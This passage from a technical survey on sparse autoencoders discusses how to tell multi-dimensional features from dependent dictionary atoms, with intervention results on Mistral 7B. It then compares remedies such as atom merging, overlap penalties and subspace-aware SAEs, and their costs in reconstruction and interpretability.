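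The first and third rows are harder to separate because three atoms that cover part of a circle can have exactly the same Gram matrix as atoms for French text, legal text and their mixture. We can tell them apart by applying two tests from Engels and colleagues to the activations. They reconstruct each input from the group's atoms alone and look at the resulting points in a plane. The first test measures the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a line. This share is high if two separate concepts often occur alone, because many points then lie on one of two lines. The second test rotates the axes to minimize the mutual information between the two coordinates, which falls to zero if two concepts vary independently. For the days of the week, the band contained 47.5% of the points, which is low compared with typical groups, and the minimum mutual information was 0.95 bits,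 which is high. The days therefore look like one two-dimensional feature.

These tests depend on the SAE's own codes, which may be wrong for a near-dependent group. Interventions on the model avoid this problem if they act on the whole span. Dalili and Mahdavi gave Mistral 7B prompts such as "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on" and removed an eight-dimensional subspace from the activation at the day's name. The probability of a weekday name as the next word fell from 90% to 45%. In the same test with months, the probability of a month name fell from 86% to 41%. Removing a random eight-dimensional subspace changed neither probability. This shows that the model uses the subspace, but the subspace may not be one indivisible feature, since removing two related concepts together could have the same effect.

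### Remedies and what they cost

Merging atoms is the simplest remedy. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the atoms of several SAEs, dropped any with a cosine of at least 0.7 to one already in the pool, and built a new SAE from the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained about as much variance as an ordinary SAE. Its automatic interpretability score rose from 0.818 to 0.850, but its scores on two tests of how well small sets of atoms isolate a concept fell from 0.269 to 0.258 and from 0.107 to 0.090. The main drawback is having to train several SAEs.

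Merging by cosine suits near-duplicates but can damage other groups. In example A, a_3 has a cosine of 0.7036 with both a_1 and a_2. If a_3 enters the pool first, the rule drops a_1 and a_2 and leaves only one atom to represent a plane. *C²R* (2026) applies a softer rule during training, which penalizes each atom together with its nearest neighbour in proportion to their squared cosine. This penalty would barely affect an equal mixture of nine atoms, where its weight is 0.11. It also ignores negative cosines, so it would have no effect on example B.

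An SAE that allows signed coefficients can merge near-opposite atoms without losing any directions. In toy data with opposite pairs that never occur together, *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows one atom replacing each pair, which halves the dictionary. Merging can slightly increase the squared error, as it did in the experiments of Nelson and colleagues.

For a multi-dimensional feature, it makes more sense to keep the subspace and stop interpreting its atoms separately. The subspace-aware SAE (SASA) of Dalili and Mahdavi does this from the start. It divides the dictionary into groups and keeps the groups with the largest joint activation, with no penalty on individual coefficients inside a group. A second penalty shrinks dimensions that a group doesn't need. On GPT-2 they used 4,096 groups of six atoms, with 20 groups active per input, and compared it with three ordinary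 SAEs of the same size and sparsity:

| | SASA | Ordinary SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction quality kept | 98.7% | 99.6–99.7% |
| Average absorption, ten concept families | 23.9% | 46.4–55.2% |
| Identifying the member of a family, such as which weekday | 86.2% | 68.9% at best |
| Automatic interpretability | 83.2% | 86.3–88.4% |

The loss in prediction quality is three to four times as large as for the ordinary SAEs, though it looks small. The lower interpretability score is unsurprising, because one description has to cover a whole group. SASA's advantage on the older first-letter test depends on the settings. With 60 active atoms instead of 120, its average absorption was 10.7%, compared with 9.1% for a BatchTopK SAE. The training also differed slightly, since only SASA used normalized inputs and a gradual increase in the learning rate.

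SASA doesn't determine what the directions inside a group mean, and groups could still depend on each other. Dalili and Mahdavi checked pairs among the 500 most active groups of a smaller SASA. The largest cosine between directions from the two groups had a median of 0.13 across pairs and exceeded 0.5 in only 0.16% of them. They did not test sets of three or more groups.

A third option is to penalize overlap. *Superposition Without Interference?* adds the sum of all squared inner products between different atoms to the training loss. Levinson contrasts such pairwise penalties with a penalty on atoms that a meta-SAE can reconstruct. The approximate RIP penalty applies the same idea to atoms that compete on one input. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) instead penalizes the overlap between one atom's encoder weights and another's decoder direction.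 Its SAEs reconstructed activations better than standard ones, but they also had a second level of atoms, so the improvement may not be due to the penalty.

A penalty on overlap helps when the near-dependence comes from absorption, because it pushes the mixed atom away from the parent and towards the pure child. When the atoms represent a circle, the penalty pushes towards the wrong dictionary. For seven atoms in a plane, the squared cosines over all pairs add up to at least 8.75. The sum reaches zero only if the dictionary keeps just two orthogonal atoms, and most inputs would then need both.

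When the problem is an arbitrary choice of atoms, changing the sparsity rule helps more, but it worsens reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues found that a TopK SAE with 64 active atoms had 9.8% unstable atoms and explained 89.2% of the variance. An SAE that used a penalty on the coefficients instead, with 62 active atoms, had only 0.3% unstable atoms but explained 83.3% of the variance. A TopK variant trained to reconstruct well at several sparsity levels was in between, with 2.8% unstable atoms and 87.6% of the variance explained.
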